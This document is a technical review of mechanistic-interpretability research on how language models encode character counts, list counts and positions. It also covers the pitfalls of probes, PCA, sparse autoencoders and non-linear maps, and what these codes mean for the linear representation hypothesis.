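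Publicly available sparse autoencoders also contain features that respond to particular stretches of the line. One in Llama is most active near character 62, and one in Gemma-2-9B near character 69. The 20 features that vary most with position have peaks spread across almost the whole line. When T-Tech projected the average activations onto the span of selected position features, the result nearly matched the original curve in both models. A similar test in Haiku gave the same result.

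A linear probe can read Haiku's count very well after layer 1, whereas in every open model the probe's best layer comes after the first two. Haiku's curve spans six dimensions, while in most of the open models three dimensions contain nearly all the variation. If more bends give finer resolution, the open models may have a coarser count.

But the designs also differ in that Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths and T-Tech used only one. If every line is 150 characters wide, the characters used and the characters remaining always add up to 150, so neither a probe nor PCA can separate them. Some of the signal in the deeper layers may therefore represent the characters remaining.

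A model can predict line breaks poorly even when a probe can decode the count from its activations. The probe works slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, but Pythia-160m predicts far fewer newlines correctly.

### Training a model towards a helix

T-Tech's measurements are correlational. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, intervened on the count in Llama-3.1-8B and then tried to improve the model by correcting the shape of its curve. In their tests on text wrapped at widths of up to 300 characters, the model's first predicted line break was an average of 13.5 characters from the correct place, allowing for the length of the next word.

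At layer 5, three principal components account for 96.8% of the variance among the average activations. Setting these components to zero raised the error on lines of 150 characters from 7.6 to 22.5, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. Replacing the components with their averages raised the error about as much as setting them to zero, so later layers depend on how these components vary, not just on their average values. This reproduces Anthropic's ablation result in a model that anyone can examine.

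For the training experiments, Todd and colleagues used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. One version, the task LoRA, learned in the usual way by predicting the next token in wrapped text. The other, the geometry LoRA, received no feedback on the model's output. Its target for a count c was a point on an ideal helix:

(cos 2πc/155, sin 2πc/155, c/155)

Three linear probes at layer 5 measured the model's current values for these coordinates. The researchers matched the helix to the size and orientation of the model's own curve, then trained the model to move the average for each count towards its target and to halve the scatter of individual activations around that average. In both versions, training changed only layers 0 to 5 and used lines of up to 150 characters.

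The geometry LoRA reduced the error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, and the task LoRA reduced it to 4.6. When the text contained at least five earlier lines, their errors differed by only 0.4 characters. The ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in the three coordinates before training, 73% after task training and 93% after geometry training.

To find out how much the helix itself contributed, the researchers repeated the training with other targets:

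| Target at layer 5 | Line-breaking error |
|---|---|
| No training | 13.5 |
| Helix, in the three probe directions | 7.3 |
| The count itself, in one probe direction | 7.9 |
| Circle, in two probe directions | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| The model's own averages, enlarged | 9.0 |
| Helix, in three random dimensions | 10.6 |
| Helix, in the three principal components | 13.2 |

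Training a single probe to output the right count improved results about nine tenths as much as the helix did, and a helix in random dimensions improved them nearly half as much. Most of the benefit seems to come from making an early activation depend more exactly on the count, whatever the shape. The shape mattered more in a second task, with questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 raised accuracy from 36% to 73%, while evenly spaced points on a line raised it to only 61%.

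Todd and colleagues also copied the three helix coordinates from each trained model into the original one, which reduced the line-breaking error only from 13.5 to 12.9 in both cases. Copying 1,024 dimensions of the geometry LoRA's activation recovered 68% of its improvement, so most of the useful change lies outside the coordinates that the training targeted. Removing the helix coordinates from the original model did little harm on lines of up to 150 characters, but removing the three principal components was very harmful.

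The probe directions therefore correlate with the count but are mostly not the ones that later layers rely on. Todd and colleagues regard their results as functional support for the earlier accounts of line breaking. The ablation supports the claim that the model uses a small count subspace, but the training results are much weaker evidence that the subspace has to contain a helix.

### Heads that count down to a target length

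Line breaking is one case of stopping at a target length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) looked for a mechanism that also handles other cases. Two of them had worked on the Haiku study. They examined only one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and began with prompts such as 'Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word "telescope".' The model almost always hits targets of up to 10 words, and its median error is below four words at a target of 24.

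The researchers first located the stored target length by copying the activation at the token "-word" from a prompt with a shorter target into the run for a prompt with a longer one. They then checked whether the model was ready to output "telescope" at the shorter length. The swap worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and abruptly failed after that, so later tokens must read the target length by layer 18.

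In that layer, only three attention heads carry a substantial signal from "-word" to later tokens. The first is most active fairly early in the sentence, the second becomes active in the middle, and the third peaks at the end. Their combined output grows smoothly as the sentence approaches its target length, whether short or long. Dunefsky and colleagues call them *countdown heads*. They don't report switching these heads off, so it isn't known how much of the decision to stop depends on them.

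The heads also work with lengths that the model has to infer. In one test, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length between backticks, followed by the start of a third. The model predicted that the third string would end at the same length. The researchers then copied the activations at the closing backticks from a prompt with strings of 10 to 24 characters into one with strings of 30, 40 or 50. This changed the predicted end of the third string to about the shorter length. The closing backticks therefore store the target length, as newlines store the line width in Haiku.

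The curves align much as they do in Haiku. The keys at the closing backticks lie on one curve, ordered by string length, and the queries at successive characters of the third string lie on a similar curve. In two of the heads, the query at a given position best matches the key for a string of about that length. In the third, early positions match the keys for longer strings, which is consistent with this head responding earlier than the other two. The similarities between queries and keys also show ringing. This model computes one set of keys for every eight heads, and these three heads share a set, so the offsets between them must come from their queries.

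Keys for different kinds of length are also related. Dunefsky and colleagues compared targets in words with the lengths of DNA sequences and random strings. For each length of one kind, they found the best-matching length of another, and the relationship between the two was almost linear (r² from 0.93 to 0.97). The model seems to use one code for all three, with a conversion factor between units.

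To look for other uses, the researchers searched 10,000 samples of text and 5,000 chats for places where the attention output of layer 18 resembled its output near the end of a planned sentence. They found matches in haikus and near the ends of tweets, fixed-length cryptographic hashes, and cells in text tables. A language model sorted the matches and the researchers chose the most interesting ones, so the examples illustrate the variety of uses but not how common they are. The search also used the whole layer's output, which includes heads other than the three.

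### Counting items in a list

An error of one character rarely spoils a line break, but it makes the answer to "How many apples are in the list?" wrong. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, studied this stricter task with lists such as "apple, apple, apple". Their tool, CountScope, copies the activation of one item into a placeholder in a short prompt that asks for a count. The number the model then outputs is taken as the count that the activation contains. They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B for text and to Qwen2.5-VL-7B for images. The table gives the probability of the correct number at each position:

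| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same item repeated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| All items different | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Objects in an image | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.76 | – | – | – | – |

When the list repeats one item, the model's representation of each occurrence contains the running count. The model appears to update this count from one item to the next. When Hasani and colleagues copied the representations of the last few items in one list over those of the first few items in another, the representation of the next item contained the first list's total plus one instead of the item's own position.

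The paper describes the result for mixed lists as slightly weaker, but from the sixth item onward the correct number is no longer the most likely one. The model may lose count, or the count may not be usable in the placeholder prompt when the items differ.

In the middle and later layers, the average activations for counts from 1 to 9 lie in order, with the larger counts closer together. Small counts become distinguishable in earlier layers than large ones. Nine points are too few to tell whether the code has several wavelengths.

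The same group studied longer lists in a later paper, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*. The next table shows how often three models gave the exact count without intermediate steps, with the average error in brackets:

| Number of items | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 38% (0.9) | 13% (2.2) | 6% (5.3) | 0% (10.5) |
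| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 80% (0.2) | 49% (0.7) | 2% (4.9) | 0% (11.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B (62 layers) | 100% (0.0) | 70% (0.3) | 40% (1.0) | 0% (4.9) |

The researchers think the decline occurs because a model builds up the count layer by layer and runs out of layers. The deepest model does best, but it also has the most parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth. Counting only exact answers as correct also makes the decline look steeper. On lists of 31 to 40 items, Gemma-3-27B is wrong more than half the time, but its average error is only one item, which would be excellent for a character count.

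Dividing the list with vertical bars helps if the model also writes down the count for each part before adding the counts up. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 38% to 95% on lists of 11 to 20 items, and from 0% to 24% on lists of 41 to 50. CountScope showed that the count starts again after each bar, much as the character count starts again after a newline. Without written subtotals, the bars made the answers worse on shorter lists. On lists of 11 to 30 items, 44% of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers equaled the size of the largest part, as if the model had reported the highest count it had stored.

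### Averages on a curve, individual activations in a cloud

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered up to ten records through passages of about 10,000 tokens and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count them. When the models answered directly, the average activations for the ten running counts lay on a curve, and three components held about 98% of the variance among those averages. But individual activations for different counts overlapped a great deal, and assigning each one to the nearest average gave the right count only 46% of the time for Qwen and 40% for Gemma.

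A linear probe could still predict the running count for Qwen with an R² of 0.91, but for counts of up to 10 that allows a typical error of nearly one item. Moving the last record's activation along the probe's direction did not reliably raise or lower the answer, although the researchers tried this on only ten prompts per model.

The codes look different when a model first lists the records in a written chain of reasoning. In Qwen, the activations at the listed items form compact clusters, and choosing the count whose average activation is nearest gives the right answer 98% of the time. However, the model numbered the items in these lists, so the activations may partly reflect a number it had just written.

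Shan and colleagues therefore used unnumbered lists for their intervention. They copied the activations from one item in the model's list onto the item before it. The model then skipped a record and continued from the later place in 24 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma, compared with 0 and 2 in the controls. The copied activations also encode the record itself, so the model could be finding its place from the last record it listed instead of from a count.

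A model can also answer wrongly because of an error after it counts. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) argues that models represent counts correctly but in directions that don't match the output weights for the digits. Retraining only those weights raised accuracy to 61–100% on four tasks when the model had to choose a digit, but didn't help in free generation. A LoRA on the attention weights reached 83% in free generation. This suggests that part of the problem is how the count reaches the token where the model answers, though the training may also have improved the count itself.

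### Where the curve is weak or missing

GPT-2 is the clearest case of a weak curve. Its averages move in a consistent direction around the plane of the first two components in only 58% of steps, compared with 99% in Llama-3.1-8B. Going from three components to six raises the explained variance only from 78.8% to 81.7%, so much of the remaining variation is spread thinly over many dimensions. The weak curve is consistent with GPT-2's poor line breaking.

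Gemma-3-4B is harder to explain. Gemma-3 models predict 64% to 75% of newlines correctly, but the best linear probe on Gemma-3-4B reaches an R² of only 0.49. The model's average activations still lie almost entirely in three dimensions. If they follow a curve that bends back on itself, a linear probe could miss much of the count. Fitting a separate probe to each range of counts would help test this.

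In Llama-3.1-8B, the ideal helix explains 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150 but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300, because the activations don't make a second turn in the same three dimensions. The count may continue in other dimensions. The geometry LoRA nevertheless improved line breaking on most widths up to 300, including widths at which the activations still didn't follow the helix well. This is another reason to doubt that the helix shape caused the improvement.

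Images give the least consistent results. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the correct number is not always the most likely one even for the first five objects, and background patches often contain more information about the count than the objects do. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* reports that, on artificial images of Go boards, linear probes can read quantities from the image-processing part of such models well beyond the range the models were trained to count, where the models' own answers fail. *Counting Circuits* (2026) notes that on simple synthetic images, a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the language model has processed the input. A successful probe on such images therefore doesn't show that the language model has an internal counter or a count curve.

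## Which methods can detect these codes, and when do they mislead?

The evidence for position codes comes mainly from linear probes, PCA, interventions and sparse autoencoders. Each method gives the same result for several different codes, and PCA can produce waves from data that contain none.

### The score of a linear probe

A linear probe can recover a count that lies on a curve. Suppose a network places its counts evenly on half a circle, without noise. Let the angle φ run from −π/2 at the lowest count to π/2 at the highest, so that the activation is (sin φ, cos φ). The probe has to predict φ from a weighted sum of these two coordinates. The second one doesn't help, because cos φ has the same value for φ and −φ. That leaves sin φ, and R² is the squared correlation between φ and sin φ. Both average zero, so

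R² = (mean of φ sin φ)² / (mean of φ² × mean of sin² φ)

= (2/π)² / (π²/12 × 1/2) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986

The linear probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.985. A noise-free half circle would give almost exactly this score, and so would a straight line with a little noise. Gurnee and colleagues themselves warn that their probe's success doesn't mean the model keeps the count on a line. The score falls only when the arc gets much longer:

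| Arc | Quarter circle | Half circle | Three quarters | Full circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of a linear probe | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.904 | 0.608 |

Extra bends can even raise the probe's score. If a curve has six coordinates that complete 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 waves, the probe can combine them to score 0.999.

A plot of the probe's average error against the count can reveal an arc that R² does not show. With 150 counts on a half circle, the probe's estimate is about 14 too high at the start, 6 too low near 43, 6 too high near 107 and 14 too low at the end. If the counts lay on a straight line with noise, the errors at each count would average close to zero.

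One can also train a separate logistic probe for each count. These probes work whether the counts lie on a line or a curve, but for a line their weight vectors would all fall along one axis. In Haiku, six components capture only 82% of the variation among the weight vectors, which is better evidence of a curve than the regression score.

A low score is harder to interpret. The information may be missing, but a full circle also scores only 0.608, even though every count has its own point on it. The probe may also have the wrong target, as the first probes of Gurnee and colleagues did. In the small GRUs, the linear probe's failure was informative because the peeling probe recovered the lists from the same activations, which showed that the information was there.

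### Why PCA finds waves in data without any

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk. Each point of the walk is the previous point plus a random step:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

Nothing in this rule repeats. Yet for a long walk of n steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the coordinate along component k follows

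cos(πkt/n)

and that component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²):

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves over the whole walk | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Share of variance | 61% | 15% | 7% | 4% | 2% | 2% |

The waves arise because PCA depends only on the inner products between points. In this many dimensions, random steps are almost orthogonal, so the squared distance between two points is proportional to the number of steps between them, wherever they are on the walk. As with the similarity tables for counts and months, a table that depends only on the number of steps between points has waves as its eigenvectors. Taking the differences between successive points recovers the steps and multiplies the amplitude of wave k by about πk/n. Adding up the steps to build the walk divides by the same factor, so the variance of wave k is proportional to 1/k²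 and the slowest wave accounts for most of the variance.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match. The result doesn't depend on the distribution of the steps, as long as they average zero and vary in many more directions than there are steps. A steady drift adds one component in its direction and leaves the others unchanged.

A three-dimensional plot of such a walk looks like a helix. The first component moves steadily in one direction, while the second and third together circle its axis about 1.2 times. A smooth curve can therefore look like a helix even if it never repeats.

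Shinn (2023) named such patterns *phantom oscillations*. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, list three possible causes: noise, smoothness along a continuum such as time, and small misalignments between observations. They add that each component typically has its own frequency, and that lower frequencies explain more of the variance. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, conclude more generally that a reduced picture of high-dimensional data can be simple, intuitive and misleading.

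Misalignment works through a different calculation, which *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) sets out for brain recordings. Suppose all neurons share one response z(t), but neuron i has the strength aᵢ and a small shift τᵢ. Then

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

When neurons share the same response z(t) but each is slightly shifted in time, PCA finds the slope z′(t) as well as z(t) itself. Without the shifts, one component would describe all the responses. If z is a single bump, z′ rises above zero and then falls below it, like one cycle of a wave. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016), simulated neurons with identical bell-shaped responses and random offsets trace a horseshoe in the plane of the first two components. The entries of a network's activation could produce the same shapes if they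 respond to similar, slightly displaced stretches of the line.

### Checks for a real wavelength

The activations may still encode the count, because a smooth curve can do so without having a wavelength of its own. The following checks are for claims about the wavelength.

In a null-curve test, the researcher generates random curves as smooth as the measured one, applies PCA to them and compares the results with those from the measured curve. The reaching study used a related test, with permuted recordings that matched the covariance of the real ones. For counts, the null curves should match how quickly similarity falls between neighbouring counts, but not any later rebound in similarity, because the rebound is part of what is being tested.

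Doubling the range of counts helps distinguish a real wave from a phantom one. If the wavelength belongs to the code, it stays the same and the curve makes twice as many turns. A phantom wave stretches to fit the new range.

*Held-out data.* Averages from new texts can rule out waves that come from sampling noise, but not waves that come from smoothness, since a smooth curve will look the same in new texts. Fitting the waves to counts up to 100 and predicting the averages for 101 to 150 is more informative. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used another kind of held-out data. They applied PCA to the outputs of transformers during training, then projected two known solutions to the task into the same plot. Because the PCA had not used these solutions, they served as independent reference points.

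Kitouni and colleagues found a helix in networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. Keeping only the leading components preserved most of the performance, but a phantom helix could also pass this test because its leading components encode the number too. Their plots also showed a split between even and odd numbers, which smoothness alone would not produce. The most specific evidence came from fitting a helix and changing its parameters. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant, while widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions.

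### A period that matches the line width

The period of about 155 characters in three open models is a good case for these checks, because every line of text in that experiment was 150 characters wide. T-Tech took the angle of each average in the plane of the first two components and fitted a straight line to the angle against the count. The report notes that the period matches the line length.

The same procedure can be applied to curves without a period. For a pure random walk over 150 counts, the straight-line fit gives a period of about 184, with an R² of 0.98. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied walks with a constant pull towards a centre. If the pull is strong enough for the walk to lose its memory well within one line, the fitted period falls to about 150. All four of T-Tech's fitted periods lie between these values:

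| Curve | Fitted period | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 184 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 | 177.1 | 0.894 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 155.1 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 154.7 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3-8B | 154.2 | 0.977 |
| Random walk with a strong pull | about 150 | – |

The angle in Llama also advances unevenly. It turns by an average of 1.94 degrees per character, or about 290 degrees over the line, while a steady rotation with a period of 155 characters would turn by nearly 350. The walk with a strong pull also turns by about 290 degrees.

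These comparison curves are too simple to explain the models completely. Three components capture 83% of the variance in a random walk and even less in the walk with a strong pull, compared with 94% to 97% in the three stronger models. A proper null would have to match the models' share too. Still, a fitted period close to the line width is weak evidence for a wavelength.

Repeating the fit with lines of 300 characters would test this directly, since a phantom period would roughly double.

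Haiku's curve is better supported. As counts get further apart, the similarities between them turn negative and then positive again. This ringing also appears in the probe vectors and the sparse features, neither of which comes from PCA. A random walk centred on its average doesn't produce it, because similarities that have turned negative stay negative at all greater distances. The curve's good fit to Fourier components adds little support, since PCA also finds waves in random walks.

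Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix has strong peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 over a range of 100 numbers. These peaks are unlikely to be phantoms, because phantoms would tend to be the slowest waves. The helix also has a period of 100, which equals the range and so deserves the same suspicion as T-Tech's period of 155.

### Editing the count without testing the ripples

Substituting average activations in Haiku showed that later layers use something in the six-dimensional count subspace. The same edit would work if the code were a straight line, because it only moves an activation from one average to another and doesn't test the points between them.

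One way to test the bends is to move an activation off the curve. Let the edit replace the current average with the midpoint between the averages for 25 and 75:

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + ½(μ₂₅ + μ₇₅)

On a straight, evenly spaced code, the midpoint between the codes for 25 and 75 is the code for 50. In the earlier example with periods of 150, 75 and 50, the midpoint is much closer to the codes for 25 and 75 (inner product 1.5 with each) than to the code for 50 (inner product −1). A model that depends on those waves should behave as if the count were about 25 or 75, or alternate between the two, while a model that uses only a slow, nearly straight part of the curve should behave as if the count were 50.

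The midpoint is an unusual activation, so if the model fails to break lines properly, the reason might only be that the edit disrupted it. Midpoints between close counts, such as 45 and 55, would serve as a control, because a straight line and a gently bent curve give nearly the same prediction there.

A less drastic test removes only the faster waves. If these provide resolution, the model should still track its approximate position on the line but be less precise about when to break it, so the probability of a newline would rise more gradually as the edited count approaches the limit. Removing all six dimensions at once can't show this, because it destroys the rough count along with the fine one.

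### Sparse autoencoders on a curve

A sparse autoencoder splits a curve into pieces because its training rewards both accurate reconstruction and low activity. If it has only a few features, it approximates the curve by mixing widely spaced directions. Adding features lets each one cover a shorter stretch, so fewer have to be active at once.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) demonstrated this with points on a circle. As the number of features grew from 4 to 8 to 24, each covered a narrower arc of the circle, and the training loss kept falling slightly. A researcher looking at the features one at a time might mistake them for 24 separate concepts.

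The worry is that a common curve could use up features that the autoencoder needs for rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues model this as an allocation problem. Suppose the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and n features on one concept leave a loss proportional to n^−β. Spending the next feature where it reduces the total loss most gives concept i a number of features proportional to

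i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, the common curves take up so many features that the number found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many concepts. In a simulation where only one concept was a curve, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

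Nobody knows the true values for a language model. The frequencies of features in two public dictionaries suggest an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05, which would put these dictionaries in the bad range. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, which Michaud and colleagues consider more realistic, extra features stopped helping at about two per dimension, one for each direction of each axis. They are unsure what happens when a curve ripples through many dimensions, as count curves do.

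If many dictionary features covered one curve, neighbouring features should point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in dictionaries for a Gemma model. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 features with a near-duplicate, but in the one they inspected, every near-duplicate was inactive. The pairs were common in an image model, though they could be copies of the same feature rather than neighbours on a curve.

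Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the count curve in Haiku into very similar ranges, so larger dictionaries did not keep cutting it more finely. This is convincing evidence about cuts along the count, but some features for the same counts split by line width. A dictionary could therefore still use extra features to divide a surface of counts and widths while the ranges of counts stay the same.

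The ten Haiku features look like pieces of the curve rather than axes, because each responds to one stretch of the line. A feature that stood for one side of an axis would respond wherever the curve lies on that side, which for a fast wave means several separate stretches. The toy experiments would predict two features per dimension, or twelve for six dimensions, so the number of features is also roughly consistent with axes.

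T-Tech ranked features by how much their average activity varied over the line, because a feature that peaks in the middle may have no correlation with the count. Automatically generated descriptions of features that track position often left out their link to position. Gurnee and colleagues at first saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and the features' roles became clear only with synthetic text that had controlled line widths.

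A magnitude code creates the opposite problem, because a method can find the right features and still miss the order of the items. For the list (b, a, a) in the toy memory with a factor of 0.4, an ideal autoencoder would find the feature for b with strength 1 and the feature for a with strength 0.56. Someone who notes only which features are active learns which symbols occurred but not their order.

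The penalty on activity can also erase late items. If a symbol is present with strength x and the penalty is λ times the feature's activity f, the autoencoder minimises

(x − f)² + λf

The best choice is f = x − λ/2, or zero if x is below λ/2. With λ = 0.1, which Michaud and colleagues use in one of their toy experiments, every strength below 0.05 becomes zero. The toy memory stores its fourth token at strength 0.064 and its fifth at 0.026, so a symbol that first occurs in fifth place would not appear in the features.

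### Maps that can find anything

If linear methods miss some codes, it is tempting to let the search use non-linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens to interchange interventions without the restriction. They replaced the rotation in DAS with any reversible function and proved that under five assumptions, every network then matches every algorithm for the task:

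- There are at most countably many inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses a sufficiently complicated map as a lookup table. Since each activation identifies its input, the map can compute the algorithm's result for that input and place it in the block to be swapped. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that leads the network to the required output. The match then comes from the map and gives no information about how the network computes.

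The experiments suggest that this danger also arises in practice. One task was to judge whether two pairs of vectors match, meaning that the vectors are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. Rotations worked much worse in the third layer of a small trained network than in the earlier layers, which would normally suggest that the intermediate results are hard to isolate there. With a flexible non-linear map, the difference between layers disappeared. The map achieved more than 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights, where guessing gives about 50%.

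In a second task, language models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The non-linear maps matched an algorithm to untrained Pythia models perfectly at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models could not do the task even after training.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. One proposed algorithm, which copies the first input vector, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Simpler maps also became sufficient as the language model learned the task, so the complexity a match requires is informative. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Using only linear maps avoids that decision but assumes the code is linear, which is the question under study. For the smallest GRUs, that assumption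 led to success rates near zero.

The additive edit for magnitude codes lies between these extremes. It has few parameters, but the limit on its inputs matters more. The edit depends only on the position, the old token and the new one, so there are 30 × 29 × 9 = 7,830 possible edits. That is too few to encode a separate answer for each of the roughly 20 trillion lists of nine tokens. When the edit succeeds on lists it wasn't fitted to, the network itself must store tokens in a way that lets one addition replace any token, whatever the others are.

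Because the formula is small, it avoids the lookup-table problem, but its success on the large GRUs showed that it can still fail to distinguish one modular code from another. A stricter version would make all entries shrink at the same rate, like the rank 1 scale of Momeni and colleagues, so that only their overall size could mark position. Training a decoder on an untrained, frozen encoder and applying the same edits would also help show how much of the edits' success depends on what the encoder has learned.

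### An order of tests for a new case

For a count, the cheapest tests can come first, because they often show that an expensive one would be uninformative.

1. Build texts in which the count varies independently of related quantities, for example by using several line widths.
2. Train a regression probe and a separate probe for each count, and plot the regression errors against the count. Repeat this on an untrained copy of the network to see how much the architecture provides by itself.
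3. Average the activations for each count and compare the similarities before applying PCA. Then compare the PCA plot with null curves, change the range of counts and predict a part of the range that was left out of the fit.
4. Look for sparse features whose average activity varies with the count, using dictionaries of at least two sizes.
5. Remove the subspace and substitute averages within it to find out whether the model uses it. If it does, use midpoints and the removal of single waves to find out whether the shape matters.

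The codes differ in the results they predict:

| Test | Single axis | Smooth curve without a fixed wavelength | Curve with fixed wavelengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression errors | Nearly cancel at each count | Depend on the count | Depend on the count |
| Fitted period when the range doubles | No period | Roughly doubles | Stays the same |
| Fit to part of the range | Predicts the rest | Fails beyond the nearest counts | Predicts the rest, if the part covers enough of each wave |
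| Substituting averages | Changes the output | Changes the output | Changes the output |
| Midpoint between distant counts | Acts as the count halfway | No general prediction | Depends on the wavelengths, often not the count halfway |

Binding needs a different order of tests, because the question is which item is at each position. The first tests are a linear probe for each position and subspace swaps with DAS. If both succeed, the network probably has separate subspaces, and a successful additive edit adds little evidence. If both fail although the network does the task, a peeling probe can test whether the items are recoverable one at a time. The next step is the additive edit, starting with one scale for all entries and allowing more freedom only if the stricter version fails. Each method should also be run on a network of equal size whose code is already known, as Csordás and colleagues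 did with GRUs trained without feedback, because otherwise a failure might come from the method.

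## Do these codes refute the linear representation hypothesis?

A code refutes the linear representation hypothesis if a trained network uses the code and the hypothesis rules it out. The first condition is fairly well established for the magnitude code in the smallest GRUs and for the six-dimensional count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the disagreement is about the second, because researchers mean different things by "linear". Csordás and colleagues distinguish the claim that features correspond to directions from the claim that features are one-dimensional. The two claims often go together, but a network could violate either one without the other.

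### Adding and scaling

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, revised that paper's definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The original wording, he wrote, had mixed up one-dimensional features with features that behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept only the mathematical sense, which has two conditions:

- Composition as addition: when several features are present, their vectors add up.
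- Intensity as scaling: a stronger instance of a feature has a longer vector in the same direction.

A feature can meet both conditions and still occupy several dimensions. Suppose its values lie on a curve, and each point on the curve defines a ray from the origin. The choice of ray then represents the feature's value, and distance along the ray represents its intensity. At zero intensity, the whole curve shrinks to the origin. Such a feature can add to others with little interference if its subspace is almost orthogonal to theirs.

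Olah considered a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity with little noise. Well-separated one-dimensional features meet it automatically, but features on a curve may not, because the vectors for neighbouring points are nearly parallel. He wasn't sure how to formalise the condition or whether it belonged in the definition.

He thought most interpretability methods would need little change to handle multi-dimensional features. A failure of mathematical linearity would be much more serious, because it would reopen basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights.

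### The circle of weekdays

Olah was responding to work on days of the week by Engels, Michaud and colleagues. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), they searched language models for features that occupy several dimensions and can't be split into simpler ones. The preprint was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Adding "One-Dimensionally" to the title made the same distinction as Olah.

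They trained a sparse autoencoder, grouped similar dictionary directions, and rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time. They then tested whether each result was *reducible*. Roughly, a feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active at the same time. A position on a map is reducible if latitude and longitude are unrelated. A circle is irreducible because, whichever way the axes are turned, each coordinate limits the other to at most two values.

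The days of the week and the months each formed a circle of this kind. Engels and colleagues then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems in modular addition, such as finding the day two days after Monday. Moving the activation along the circle changed the answer predictably, so the models use the circle.

It is less clear that the circle is continuous. Olah suggested that if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would favour one multi-dimensional feature over a collection of one-dimensional ones. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined how sensitive models are to small changes around the circle and whether activations ever occupy the arcs between days. Both analyses gave little evidence that the arcs represent anything, so the paper favours seven separate spokes over a ring. This is compatible with a plane that resists splitting, because seven evenly spaced spokes don't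 line up with two perpendicular axes.

### What the magnitude code violates

In the toy memory with a factor of 0.4, take each feature to be a token in a particular place. The list (b, a, a) is then the sum

e(b) + 0.4 e(a) + 0.16 e(a)

This fits the additive statement of the hypothesis that Wattenberg and Viégas give, as well as the formula in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026),

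h = emb(C₁) + emb(C₂) + … + emb(Cₙ)

where each C is a concept and emb(C) its vector. The formula places no limits on these vectors, so the one for "a in second place" can be a shorter copy of the one for "a in first place".

The trained GRUs also appear to be at least approximately additive, because the additive edits usually produce the right list regardless of the other tokens. The main experiment against the hypothesis therefore supports its additive part.

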